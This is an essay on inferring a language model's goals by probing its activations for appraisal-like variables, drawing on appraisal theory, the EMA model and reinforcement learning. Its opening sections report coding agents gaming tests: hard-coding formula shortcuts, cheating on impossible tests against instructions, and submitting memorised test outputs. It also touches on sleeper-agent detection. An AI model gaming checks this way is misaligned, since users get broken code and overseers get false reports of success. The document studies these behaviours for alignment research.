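# Probing for appraisal-like variables to uncover the goals a model represents

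## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Appraisal theory, a psychological account of emotion, holds that people's emotional reactions to an event depend on how they evaluate, or appraise, it: whether it matters to their goals, whether it helps or hinders them, and whether they can do anything about it. Because appraisals depend on goals, an observer who knows how someone appraised an event can often guess what that person wanted. Researchers might be able to infer a large language model's goals in the same way, if the model computes something like appraisals and they can find them among its internal calculations.

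A small programming task shows why someone would want to uncover the goals a model represents. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as a coding agent, writing code, testing it and revising it. The agent had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, and one test required the function to run about five times faster than Python's built-in sum function. Correct code kept failing. The agent then noticed that the test lists were all evenly spaced sequences, whose sum can be calculated with a short formula, so it wrote code that looked for such sequences and applied the formula, and this code passed the tests. In another run, the code checked only ten numbers before using the formula, so it would return a wrong total for many longer lists.

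Does an agent like this aim to write correct code, or only to pass tests? We can't tell from its everyday work, because correct code usually passes the tests.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of one set of these tasks, drawn from real software projects, even though it was instructed to stop and report faulty tests. On short, self-contained problems, the same kind of instruction reduced its cheating rate to 1%, from 92% under looser wording. A goal is an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about across changing circumstances. By that standard, it is unclear whether passing the tests was a goal for GPT-5, because under strict instructions it cheated often on one set of tasks and rarely on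 the other.

The same doubt arises with more recent agents. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent turned in a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs, which is hard to read as an honest attempt. But weaker models showed larger gaps than stronger ones, so much of the shortfall may come from lack of skill. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability to succeed, and that an agent with other goals may behave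 well because it finds doing so useful.

The proposal is to look instead at how the model evaluates events as it works. If its internal calculations encode whether events help or hinder, and if those evaluations depend on a goal, then we should be able to infer the goal from the pattern of evaluations over many events. Psychologists and computer scientists call this reverse appraisal.

For the coding agent, the useful events are those for which the two candidate goals predict different evaluations. If correct code fails a mistaken test, that is a setback for an agent that pursues passing tests but at most a nuisance for one that pursues correct code. If code written to fit the test cases passes, the test-passing agent has succeeded, while the agent that pursues correct code has made no progress. When broken code fails a sound test, both goals predict the same bad evaluation, so measuring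 it more precisely won't distinguish them.

Sofroniew and colleagues happened to record something close to the second event. They tracked an internal signal for the concept "desperate" through the summation task. The signal rose as correct attempts failed, dropped when the formula trick passed, and partly rose again while the agent rechecked its work. We would expect a drop at that moment if the agent's goal was to pass. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single transcript, and the signal may have dropped simply because the text's tone had become cheerful.

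### Activations, probes and steering

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing intermediate numbers, called activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three activations: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output equals the second activation, and the other two don't affect it. For the input 2, 3, 4, the activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9.

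A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to predict some property from activations. A probe that looks for *i* + *j* in the first activation will get it right every time, because the first activation is *i* + *j*. But the network never uses that number, as we can see by steering, which means adding something to the activations and watching what changes. Adding 10 to the first activation leaves the output at 9, while adding 10 to the middle one raises it to 19. The probe's perfect score is therefore evidence that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

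Language models work on a larger scale, with thousands of activations at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), but the logic carries over. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, describe the usual recipe. For a property measured by a single number, the probe computes

ŷ = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples. To find out whether the coding agent registers a failed test, researchers would collect *h* just after many test reports, label each one "passed" or "failed", and fit *w* and *b*. The weights then define a direction in the space of activations, along which the predicted score rises fastest. Steering adds a multiple of some direction *v*:

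*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength of the push. The direction can be the probe's own weights. It can also be the average activation in one kind of text minus the average in another. Researchers have found a direction for refusal in this second way, by comparing requests that models refuse with requests they carry out, and pushing along it strongly changes how often a model refuses.

Probes are attractive because activations hold information that a model's output doesn't reveal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the right answer from models that had just given a wrong one. But a model may not use the information a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early probing research largely assumed it did. A probe for failed tests might respond to the word "FAILED" in a log, or to leftover information that later layers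 ignore. One partial check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels; if it does nearly as well, its accuracy on the real labels means little. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form too complicated for a simple probe. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them, and they list judging a model's alignment or safety from probe results among the improper uses.

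Steering gives stronger evidence, but pushing along one direction can disturb several things at once, and a direction that works on one kind of input may fail on another. Even a clean result may not identify the goal. On the summation task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the formula trick 30% of the time without steering, 100% of the time with a modest push towards "desperate", and 0% of the time with an equal push the other way. This direction therefore influences whether the model fails honestly or cheats. But the experiment does not show what the agent was trying to achieve, because an agent can be desperate to achieve almost any goal.

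### Two distinctions

A represented goal is one that a model's activations encode. It may be the model's own, its user's, or a fictional character's. A pursued goal is one that steers the model's own choices. A model that reads about a jewel thief will probably represent the wish to steal the diamond, but that is no reason to think the model pursues the theft. A coding agent is a harder case because it can't follow the user's request without representing the user's wish for correct code. Finding "correct code" in its activations would therefore not show that it pursues correct code.

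The experiment by Arghal and colleagues gives some idea of how the goal a model represents can differ from the goal it pursues. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through a grid towards a goal square. They used probes to recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate position of the goal. They also tested the agent on grids that held a key but no door for it to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key, so something outside the assigned task was affecting its choices. But it is doubtful that "get the key" counts as a pursued goal, since about 97% of the agent's moves on these grids were optimal.

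The other distinction is between descriptive encodings, which represent what something is like, and evaluative encodings, which represent how favourable it is for some agent in some situation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) gives the example of ice cream, which a model may represent as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative). Similarly, "three tests failed" is a description, and "this is going badly" is an evaluation. Programmers nearly always write about failed tests as bad news, so a probe trained to find the evaluation can score well by detecting the description instead.

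Gilg and colleagues, who study models' choices between tasks, use three criteria for calling a direction evaluative. It should predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, its response to a given task should change when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and steering along it should change what the model chooses. The second criterion best rules out directions that only describe the task, because a description can stay the same when the evaluation changes, just as ice cream stays cold when someone stops liking it.

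An appraisal is narrower than an evaluative representation because it is an evaluation of an event in light of an agent's goals, beliefs and abilities. Liking ice cream, for example, is evaluative but doesn't require a goal. A direction could pass all three of these tests and still be a poor guide to goals.

### The argument in five premises

The inference from internal evaluations to a pursued goal needs at least the following.

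1. Appraisals depend on goals. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, point out that one event may frighten one person, excite another and leave a third cold, depending on how each appraises it. Part of that appraisal is whether the event is relevant to the person's concerns, and the answer will differ between people who want different things. A model might instead mark failed tests as bad out of habit, because human programmers complain about them. Its evaluations would then carry no information about what it pursues.

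2. Models encode appraisals. There is direct evidence for this in one setting. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, worked with people's short accounts of emotional events. They found directions for appraisals such as pleasantness and personal responsibility in a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B. Steering along them changed the emotion that the model attributed to the person, for example from sadness towards guilt when they strengthened personal responsibility. These were appraisals of other people's lives.

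3. The appraisals concern the model's own goals. This is a much bigger step than it may look. A language model produces text in the voice of some persona, by default a helpful assistant, while it also keeps track of its user and of anyone the text mentions. The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found respond to the emotions of all of these characters. They could not rule out that the model has separate representations for the assistant, but they did not find any.

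4. Goals can be recovered from the appraisals. Even a perfect reading of a bad evaluation leaves many candidates. An agent that evaluates a failed test as a setback may be pursuing correct code, a passing result, the user's approval or an early end to the task. Only a well-chosen range of events could narrow these down, and the answer also depends on what the agent believes about each event.

5. The readings stay reliable where they matter. The method would be most valuable on models whose goals nobody knows, in situations unlike those that supplied the training examples for the probe. One encouraging result, which Barez and colleagues report, concerns "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger sets off hidden harmful behaviour. Simple probes told triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, although the probes' training examples contained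 neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But the researchers there knew which behaviour they were looking for, and could check the probe against it.

The argument depends on all five premises, but some failures are easier to notice than others. If models encode no appraisals, the method returns nothing and its users will probably notice. If the appraisals belong to somebody else, the method may return a clear and well-supported answer about the wrong agent. Researchers have tested the premises separately, but no experiment appears to have run the whole inference, from internal appraisals to a goal that the experimenters did not already know.

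An appraisal here is a computation that depends on a goal and affects what happens next, and it could exist in a system that feels nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that the "functional emotions" they describe do not imply subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross also set feeling aside, but still think the evidence falls short. In their view, the emotion directions look more like a learned representation of what emotion words mean than like states that reorganise how the model works. This worry matters more than the question of feeling for inferring goals, because a model can represent what a setback is without representing the failed test as a setback to anything it pursues.

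## How appraisal theory defines and computes relevance, congruence and coping potential

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* illustrates appraisal with two people who react differently to losing their jobs. Suppose one has rent to pay, while the other was about to resign and will now get severance pay. The layoff is highly relevant to both, but it hinders the first person's goals and helps the second's. If the first person has another job offer, her coping potential, or ability to deal with the loss, is high.

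### What the psychologists mean by the three variables

Smith and Lazarus (1990), in *Emotion and Adaptation*, treat an emotion as the expression of a person's appraisal that their situation involves a particular kind of harm or benefit. They contrast emotions with reflexes, such as an eye blink, which tie a fixed response to a fixed stimulus. Reflexes can't deal with threats in general because threats take too many forms, such as an odour, a moving shadow or, among humans, a patronising remark. These have only their potential for harm in common, so an animal that can recognise harm as such has a great advantage. If this is right, very different events should receive similar appraisals when they bear on a goal in the same way, which would make appraisals useful for identifying the goal.

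*Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) gives the definition that most of the field shares. Appraisal is a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for a person's well-being, which depends on whether events satisfy or obstruct the person's "concerns". An event is goal-relevant if it bears on a concern, and goal-congruent if it satisfies the concern. Coping potential is the person's ability to do something about the event. Concerns include needs, attachments, values and beliefs as well as current goals, so they cover more than the outcomes that someone's choices tend to bring about. A person may grieve over a football team's defeat without having done anything to help it win. An appraisal could therefore reveal something that an agent cares about but does not pursue.

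Theorists agree on these three variables, along with certainty and agency (who or what caused the event), but their full lists differ. Klaus Scherer, whose component process model is the most detailed of the theories, arranges appraisals into four checks. A textbook chapter, *Component Process Model (CPM; Scherer, 2001)*, lists them in order:

1. Relevance: is the event new, is it pleasant, and does it matter to my goals?
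2. Implications: who caused it, what will follow, does it help or hinder my goals, and how urgent is it?
3. Coping potential: can anyone control it, do I have the power to do so, and can I adjust to the consequences?
4. Normative significance: does it fit my own standards and those of other people?

Lazarus has no separate variables for novelty or pleasantness. He does include the type of goal at stake, which Scherer doesn't, and he treats moral standards as one more thing an event can help or hinder. As Moors and colleagues note, he allows only two values for congruence, whereas Scherer uses a continuous scale.

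The disagreement over pleasantness matters for finding goals. Cake tastes pleasant to a dieter although eating it hinders the diet, so a signal for pleasantness would be positive and a signal for goal congruence would be negative. An observer could learn about the diet only from the second. The two signals would usually agree, since people mostly seek out pleasant things, so it would be easy to mistake one for the other. A signal for Scherer's fourth check could also be mistaken for goal congruence. For example, a language model might encode that lying is wrong, but this would not show that it was pursuing honesty.

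### How EMA represents a situation

The psychological definitions don't specify how anyone works out whether an event helps a goal, or by how much. Marsella, Gratch and Petta argue in *Computational Models of Emotion* that programming a theory exposes such gaps, because the programmer has to fill them before the program will run. Marsella and Gratch's program EMA (short for "Emotion and Adaptation") fills them for Lazarus's theory. It originally controlled "virtual humans", simulated characters with whom trainees could practise difficult conversations.

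EMA starts from a representation also used in planning software, which Marsella and Gratch (2009) call the causal interpretation. It is the agent's current picture of its situation and contains past events, the present state of the world and possible future actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects. Links between actions record when one makes another possible or interferes with it. Each possible effect has a probability, and each state of the world has a utility between −100 and 100, which measures how much the agent wants it. The agent also keeps track of what it intends to do, and what it thinks others want and intend.

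Marsella and Gratch demonstrated EMA by simulating an incident in their lab. They were filming actors when a pigeon flew in through the window, and one actor went through what looked like surprise, fear, aggression and concern for the bird in 2.6 seconds. In the simulation, the agent hears an unexpected sound, turns and sees the bird approaching. It infers that the bird may attack, which could lead to injury, a state with a large negative utility. The agent holds an umbrella, but the bird is too close for it to swing, so control is low and EMA predicts fear. The agent backs away, which happens to give it room to swing, and fear becomes anger. Then the bird gets caught in the other actor's hair, and the probability of an attack drops to zero.

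The agent wants to avoid injury throughout. Its emotion changes only because it revises its beliefs about what will happen or what it can do.

### How it computes the appraisals

In EMA, appraisal itself is simple. The program checks every state in the causal interpretation and fills in a set of values for it, which it updates whenever the agent learns or infers something. The main rules come from Gratch and Marsella (2004), in *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*:

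- Relevance depends on the size of the utility, whatever its sign. EMA ignores anything with a utility between −1 and 1.
- Desirability is EMA's version of goal congruence. An event is desirable if it promotes a state with positive utility or prevents one with negative utility, and undesirable in the opposite cases.
- Likelihood is the probability of the outcome.
- Controllability is the agent's chance of putting things right. EMA looks for known actions that would restore a threatened goal or undo a bad outcome, and takes the highest probability of success among them.
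- Changeability is the chance that the situation will change without the agent's doing anything.

The last two cover only part of coping potential. Gratch and Marsella also list adaptability, meaning whether the person can live with the consequences, but EMA has no measure of it.

EMA then converts these values into emotions. A desirable outcome produces hope while uncertain and joy once certain. An undesirable outcome produces fear while uncertain and distress (renamed sadness in 2009) once certain. The emotion's intensity is the size of the outcome's desirability multiplied by its likelihood. In the 2009 version, an undesirable event that someone else caused produces anger if the agent has some control over it. This is why the actor's fear turned to anger when she could use the umbrella.

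Most events matter only as a means to something else, so EMA also needs to assign value to intermediate steps. Gratch and Marsella (2004), in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, value a step by how much it adds to the chance of reaching the final goal. Suppose a goal worth 100 has a 72% chance of success, and one of the steps towards it has a 90% chance. The rest of the plan must then have an 80% chance, because 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8. If the agent has only a 10% chance of completing this step some other way, the step is worth 100 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 72. If it has a 90% chance, the step is worth only 8. Two steps that a plan needs equally can therefore get very different appraisals, and a strong appraisal may mark a step that is hard to replace. If a coding agent sees no other way to get correct code accepted, for example, it might treat a failed test as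 a serious setback even though it doesn't value passing tests for its own sake.

### A threatened goal that becomes safe

Here is an invented example that uses EMA's formulas. A gardener wants tomato plants standing in her vegetable bed on 1 June, and this outcome has a utility of 80. If she plants seedlings now, they will survive with probability 0.9, unless there is a late frost, which has probability 0.5 and would kill them. After a frost, she would have a 0.2 chance of finding replacements in time. Gratch and Marsella calculate the probability of a threatened goal as

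P(goal) = P(plan works) × [1 − P(threat)] + P(repair) × P(threat)

which gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

EMA appraises the planting and the frost separately. The planting produces hope of intensity 80 × 0.9 = 72, and the frost produces fear of intensity 80 × 0.5 = 40. The usual approach in decision theory would combine them into a single expected value, 80 × 0.55 = 44. Gratch and Marsella deliberately keep the two appraisals separate so that an agent can feel both hope and fear about the same goal.

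Now suppose either that the forecast changes and the frost is no longer coming, or that a neighbour offers spare plants, which raises the chance of repair to 0.8.

| Situation | P(frost) | P(repair) | P(goal) | Hope | Fear | Coping potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost forecast | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 72 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Forecast changes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 72 | 0 | no threat left |
| Neighbour offers plants | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 72 | 40 | 0.8 |

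The new forecast and the neighbour's offer make the goal about equally safe, but they change the appraisals differently. The forecast removes the fear. The offer improves the gardener's ability to respond but leaves her fear at 40, because the frost is as likely as before and just as bad for the seedlings. I doubt many real gardeners would be just as afraid after the offer, but the example shows why someone who probes for these variables should measure congruence and coping potential separately.

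If the goal changes instead, the signs reverse. A rival who has the same probabilities as the gardener but wants the bed empty on 1 June, with a utility of −80, reacts to the same forecast with hope of 40 and to the planting with fear of 72. Reverse appraisal would exploit this dependence on goals.

### Coping changes plans, beliefs and goals

Coping follows appraisal, and Gratch and Marsella describe it as appraisal run backwards. EMA selects the most intense current appraisal, identifies the beliefs, utilities or intentions that produced it, and tries to change one of them.

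Their example is Dr. Tom, an invented oncologist whose patient, an eleven-year-old boy called Jimmy, has incurable cancer and is in severe pain. Large doses of morphine would help, but Dr. Tom believes that they would hasten Jimmy's death, an outcome with a utility of −100 for him. He can cope in several ways:

- Planning: he looks for an action that would remove the threat, or decides not to give the drug.
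- Wishful thinking: he lowers his estimate of the chance that morphine hastens death.
- Positive reinterpretation: he raises the value he places on relieving Jimmy's suffering, perhaps until it outweighs the harm and he gives the drug.
- Disengagement: he comes to care less about the outcome.
- Acceptance: he still wants to prolong Jimmy's life but gives up his intention to do so.

Coping potential largely determines how an EMA agent copes. The agent tends to plan or act when control is high and to wait when the situation may improve by itself. When neither is true, it changes its beliefs, utilities or intentions. Gratch and Marsella know this is unorthodox, since a rational agent shouldn't be able to wish away a fact or a goal. They allow only small changes at a time, and the agent reverses any that events contradict.

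Goals can be inferred from appraisals because goals shape them, but coping makes this harder in EMA because it lets appraisals shape goals too. If Dr. Tom stops showing distress about the morphine, he may have found another treatment, convinced himself that the drug is harmless, or stopped caring. His goal has changed only in the last case, but the fading distress looks the same in all three.

### Do equal appraisals produce equal emotions?

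If the surface details of an event affect emotion only through appraisal, two quite different situations should produce the same emotion whenever people appraise them the same way. *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* (Gratch, Cheng and Marsella, 2015) tested this with two games.

They began with an imaginary game in which two players take turns flipping a coin, and the first to get four heads wins $100. At the start, each has an even chance of winning. One player then takes the lead, but the other catches up and both have three heads, so their chances are even again. EMA therefore predicts that the leading player's hope and joy will rise with the lead and return to their starting levels when it disappears.

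The real games had the same structure. In one, 49 people played Battleship, a board game in which players guess the positions of each other's ships, and the first to sink all four of their opponent's ships won. In the other, 78 people played MouseWars, a computer game in which players pressed keys as fast as they could to improve their odds on a roulette wheel, which moved a mouse towards one player's goal or the other's. The experimenters rigged both games, using a Battleship opponent who could secretly see the participant's board and a script that controlled the roulette wheel. The players rated their hope, joy, chance of winning and the importance of winning on 100-point scales before the game, when their lead was largest, and once their opponent had caught up.

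| Average change in rating | Battleship: hope | Battleship: joy | MouseWars: hope | MouseWars: joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From start to lead | +10.3 | +7.6 | +8.2 | +11.9 |
| From lead to level | −15.9 | −11.1 | −8.5 | −7.4 |
| From start to level | −5.6 | −3.5 | +0.3 | +4.6 |

All eight changes in the first two rows were in the predicted direction. Six were statistically significant, and the other two narrowly missed significance. None of the differences between the start and the later tie was significant. Players who cared more about winning also reported stronger emotions, although for hope in MouseWars this was only a trend.

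I would call this moderate support for appraisal equivalence, though Gratch and colleagues see it as strong. Failing to find a difference between two points is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal, and with 49 players a drop of 5.6 points in hope could easily be real. The experiment also tested only two appraisals, probability and importance. It didn't vary coping potential or blame, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that simpler explanations based on those two appraisals alone are still possible.

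The players' own appraisals are more interesting for recovering goals. The real odds were the same at the start and at the later tie, but in MouseWars the players' average estimate of their chance of winning fell from 67 to 61, while their average rating of the importance of winning rose from 63 to 69. Only the change in importance was significant. Multiplying the two averages, as EMA's formula for hope suggests, gives about 42 both times. The players seem to have wanted the win a bit more, expected it a bit less, and reported about the same hope. In Battleship the same calculation gives 37 and then 42, although reported hope fell slightly, so the formula is a rough guide at best. Still, a measure of hope mixes how much an agent wants something with how likely it thinks it is, so an observer who wants to know about the goal has to find out the belief separately.

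### The same variables in reinforcement learning

EMA needs someone to write down the agent's plans and utilities. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and it computes quantities along the way that look a lot like appraisals. The value of a state, *v*(*s*), is the total reward the agent expects from there onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The value of an action, *q*(*s*, *a*), is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, the temporal-difference error is

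*δ* = *r* + *γv*(*s*′) − *v*(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount on later rewards. A positive error means that things have turned out better than the agent expected.

In *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023) use these quantities to formalise part of Scherer's model. They define goal relevance as the absolute value of the temporal-difference error. Goal conduciveness, Scherer's term for congruence, keeps the error's sign and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an event that meets expectations. For coping potential, they formalise Scherer's "power" as the average value of the available actions minus the value of the worst one, so power is zero if every action leads to the same result. In their example, a computer error makes a trainee despair because he doesn't know what to do, and makes an expert angry because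 he can fix it but will lose time.

The formulas were tested on short stories about people using technology, each matched with a small decision problem built by hand. In the fear story, someone with no computer skills is taking an online exam when the internet connection fails. The simulated agent had learned to expect success, and after the failure it had only one action left, which led to a bad outcome, so its temporal-difference error was negative and its power was zero. A classifier then turned the appraisals into predicted emotions. In the first experiment, 42 people rated how strongly the characters in seven stories would feel each of seven emotions, and the model accounted for 65% of the variation in the average ratings. When 30 other people matched each story with a single emotion, this rose to 92%. Four more stories, about anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, differed only in suddenness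 and power. On these, the model accounted for 29% of the variation in the ratings and 62% in the matching task.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the stories to fit Scherer's profiles of each emotion, built the decision problems to fit the stories, and trained the classifier on artificial data from Scherer's own table. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can express this part of the theory and that people recognise the emotions the theory assigns to each story, but not that people compute temporal-difference errors when something goes wrong.

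The translation also changes the meaning of the variables. Suppose, for simplicity, that the value of a state is the utility of the gardener's goal multiplied by its probability, with no discount. The value is 44 while she expects frost and 72 after the forecast changes, which gives a temporal-difference error of +28. The neighbour's offer instead raises the value from 44 to 68, an error of +24. EMA distinguished between these two pieces of good news, but their temporal-difference errors are nearly the same, because a state's value already includes whatever the agent can do to improve the situation.

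Expected events are another difficulty. If the gardener is certain by the last day of May that her plants will be standing on 1 June, then reaching her goal produces an error of zero, and the event has no goal relevance by Zhang and colleagues' definition. EMA, by contrast, would give her joy of 80. The state value is high just before the success, so a researcher who looked for both state value and error in a language model would be more likely to notice the goal than one who looked only for the error.

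The published formula for power has a stranger consequence. Suppose an agent has two options, each worth 2. The average equals the minimum, so power is zero. Now add a third option worth −10. The average falls to −2, the minimum to −10, and power rises to 8, although the agent can do no better than before. A measure closer to the everyday idea would be the gain from acting over not acting:

coping gain = (value of the best action) − (value of doing nothing)

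In this example, if doing nothing is one of the options worth 2, the gain is zero with or without the third option. This calculation is a simplification, not Zhang and colleagues' formula, and has its own faults. It needs a clear "do nothing" option, which a language model may not have mid-conversation. It also omits the other half of coping potential, the ability to adjust to what one cannot change.

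### Which objections matter for finding goals

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion challenges the step from appraisals to emotions. On this view, words such as "fear" and "anger" don't correspond to fixed patterns of appraisal or bodily response. The brain constructs each episode by interpreting sensations using concepts learned from language and culture. Appraisal theorists reply that they don't need a fixed list of emotions either. Moors and colleagues point out that a handful of continuous variables can produce an unlimited number of emotional states, including many that have no name. EMA's emotion labels are also mostly a convenience, because the program selects coping strategies based on the appraisals behind them.

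Someone who only wants to know about goals can ignore this dispute if they measure appraisals directly, but not if they rely on emotion words. If Barrett is right that emotion words have no fixed pattern of appraisal behind them, then we can't even infer from a signal for "desperate" that some goal is in trouble.

Other critics doubt that appraisals cause emotions at all. According to Marsella and Gratch, some theorists treat appraisal as the cause of an emotion, some as part of it, and some as a justification that people come up with afterwards for what their bodies are already doing. In 1980 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that emotions don't depend on conscious thought. Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, replies that this doesn't threaten appraisal theory as Magda Arnold first proposed it, and that the emphasis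 on conscious appraisal came from Lazarus. Marsella and Gratch similarly answer that appraisal in EMA is always fast, and that any delay comes from the perception and reasoning that supply it with information. But they accept that causes unrelated to an event can affect emotions and appraisals, and cite findings that sad music makes hills seem steeper and tests more difficult.

For finding goals, it matters little whether an appraisal causes an emotion or is part of one, because the appraisal depends on the goal either way. After-the-fact justification would be a serious problem, because a model that explains why a failed test was "frustrating" may only be repeating what a person would say, which need not reflect any evaluation that affected its choices. Stray influences like the sad music also matter, and the tone of a text may be one.

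The most serious objection is circularity. If a psychologist infers from a man's shouting that something has blocked his goals, citing the blocked goal doesn't explain the shouting. The pigeon simulation comes close to this. Marsella and Gratch chose the actor's beliefs, utilities and reaction times after watching the video, and they acknowledge that these were best guesses that left them a lot of freedom to fit the data. Even with that freedom, the simulation predicted anger when the bird was hurt, whereas the actor seemed to show concern. Researchers can avoid circularity by establishing the goal and the odds independently of the reaction, as Gratch and colleagues did when they rigged the games and asked players beforehand how much they wanted to win.

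Researchers who study language models can make the same circular argument. Suppose they assume that a coding agent wants to pass its tests, label every failed test "bad for the agent", and train a probe on those labels. The probe will probably succeed, and its success will seem to confirm the goal they assumed when they wrote the labels. To avoid this, they would have to give the agent different goals for the same event and check whether its evaluation of the event changes to match.

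## Working back from evaluations to goals

Someone who knows about the frost forecast can work out whether the gardener or her rival wants the tomatoes by seeing which of them is afraid of the frost. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) describes appraisal as a function that takes an event and a person's mental state and returns an emotion. Reverse appraisal takes the event and the emotion and returns the mental state.

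Several mental states could usually have produced the same emotion, so the answer has to be a set of probabilities. Bayes' rule gives them:

P(goal | appraisals, events) ∝ P(appraisals | goal, beliefs, events) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal seemed before we looked at the appraisals. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable these appraisals would be if the agent had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we multiply the two terms for every candidate goal, then scale the results to add up to 1. To calculate the likelihood, we need a forward model, which is a theory of how an agent with given goals and beliefs would appraise each event. EMA is one example.

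The formula treats the appraisals as known, but people see only each other's faces, and researchers would see only the output of a probe. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, deal with this by adding up over all the emotions that the person might be feeling:

P(beliefs, desires | expression, outcome) ∝ P(beliefs, desires) × Σ P(expression | emotion) × P(emotion | beliefs, desires, outcome)

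A smile might come from joy or from embarrassment, and each explanation is weighted by its probability. For a language model, the probe's reading would correspond to the smile, and the true appraisal to the emotion. An unreliable probe can therefore still be useful if we know how unreliable it is.

### A coding agent with two possible goals

Imagine a coding agent that wants either to pass its tests or to write correct code, and suppose that the two goals seem equally likely at first. Three things happen while it works:

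| Event | If it wants to pass the tests | If it wants correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes a valid test that the code fails | good | bad |
| Someone adds a valid test that exposes a bug | bad | good |
| The server goes down | bad | bad |

Deleting the failed test brings a passing result closer, but it leaves the bug in the code and makes it harder to notice. The new test makes it harder to pass but easier to fix the bug.

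A probe reads whether the agent evaluates each event as good or bad. It is right 80% of the time, and its errors on different events are independent. It reads "good" for the deletion and "bad" for the new test. If the agent wants to pass the tests, both readings are correct, and the probability of getting them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the agent wants correct code, both are wrong, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The readings are therefore 16 times as likely if the agent wants to pass the tests, and the probability that it has this goal rises from 0.5 to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94.

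The server outage leaves the odds at 16 to 1, because a reading of "bad" has a probability of 0.8 under either goal.

The seemingly near-conclusive result from two readings of a mediocre probe depends heavily on the prior and on whether the probe's errors are independent. If we had started with a 1% chance that the agent wanted to pass the tests, the same readings would raise it to only 14%. Independence matters even more. Ten readings of "good" for ten deleted tests would favour "passing tests" by more than a million to one if the errors were independent. But if the probe makes the same mistake about every deletion, perhaps because programmers write cheerfully about removing things, the ten readings provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are 4 to 1.

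Bayes' rule also can't identify a goal that isn't on the list. Suppose the agent wants to finish early. It would welcome the deletion and dislike the new test, just as it would if it wanted to pass the tests. With all three goals on the list and equal priors, "passing tests" and "finishing early" each get a probability of 0.48. With only the original two, "passing tests" gets 0.94, even though the agent doesn't have that goal.

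### How people infer goals from emotions

People often make this kind of inference, and psychologists have measured how they do it. de Melo and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against an animated character called Ethan, who always defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. There were two versions of Ethan, which differed only in their facial expressions. One smiled when both players had cooperated and looked regretful when he had exploited the participant by defecting while they cooperated. The other reversed these expressions. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second.

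A smile thus had opposite effects depending on what Ethan was smiling about. In a larger experiment, 1,256 people saw one of five expressions after one of the game's four outcomes. Averaged over the outcomes, Ethan's expression had no significant effect on how likely people thought he was to cooperate next. It mattered only in combination with the outcome. Similarly, researchers who use a probe to measure how often a language model evaluates things as good will learn little about its goals unless they also record what it was evaluating.

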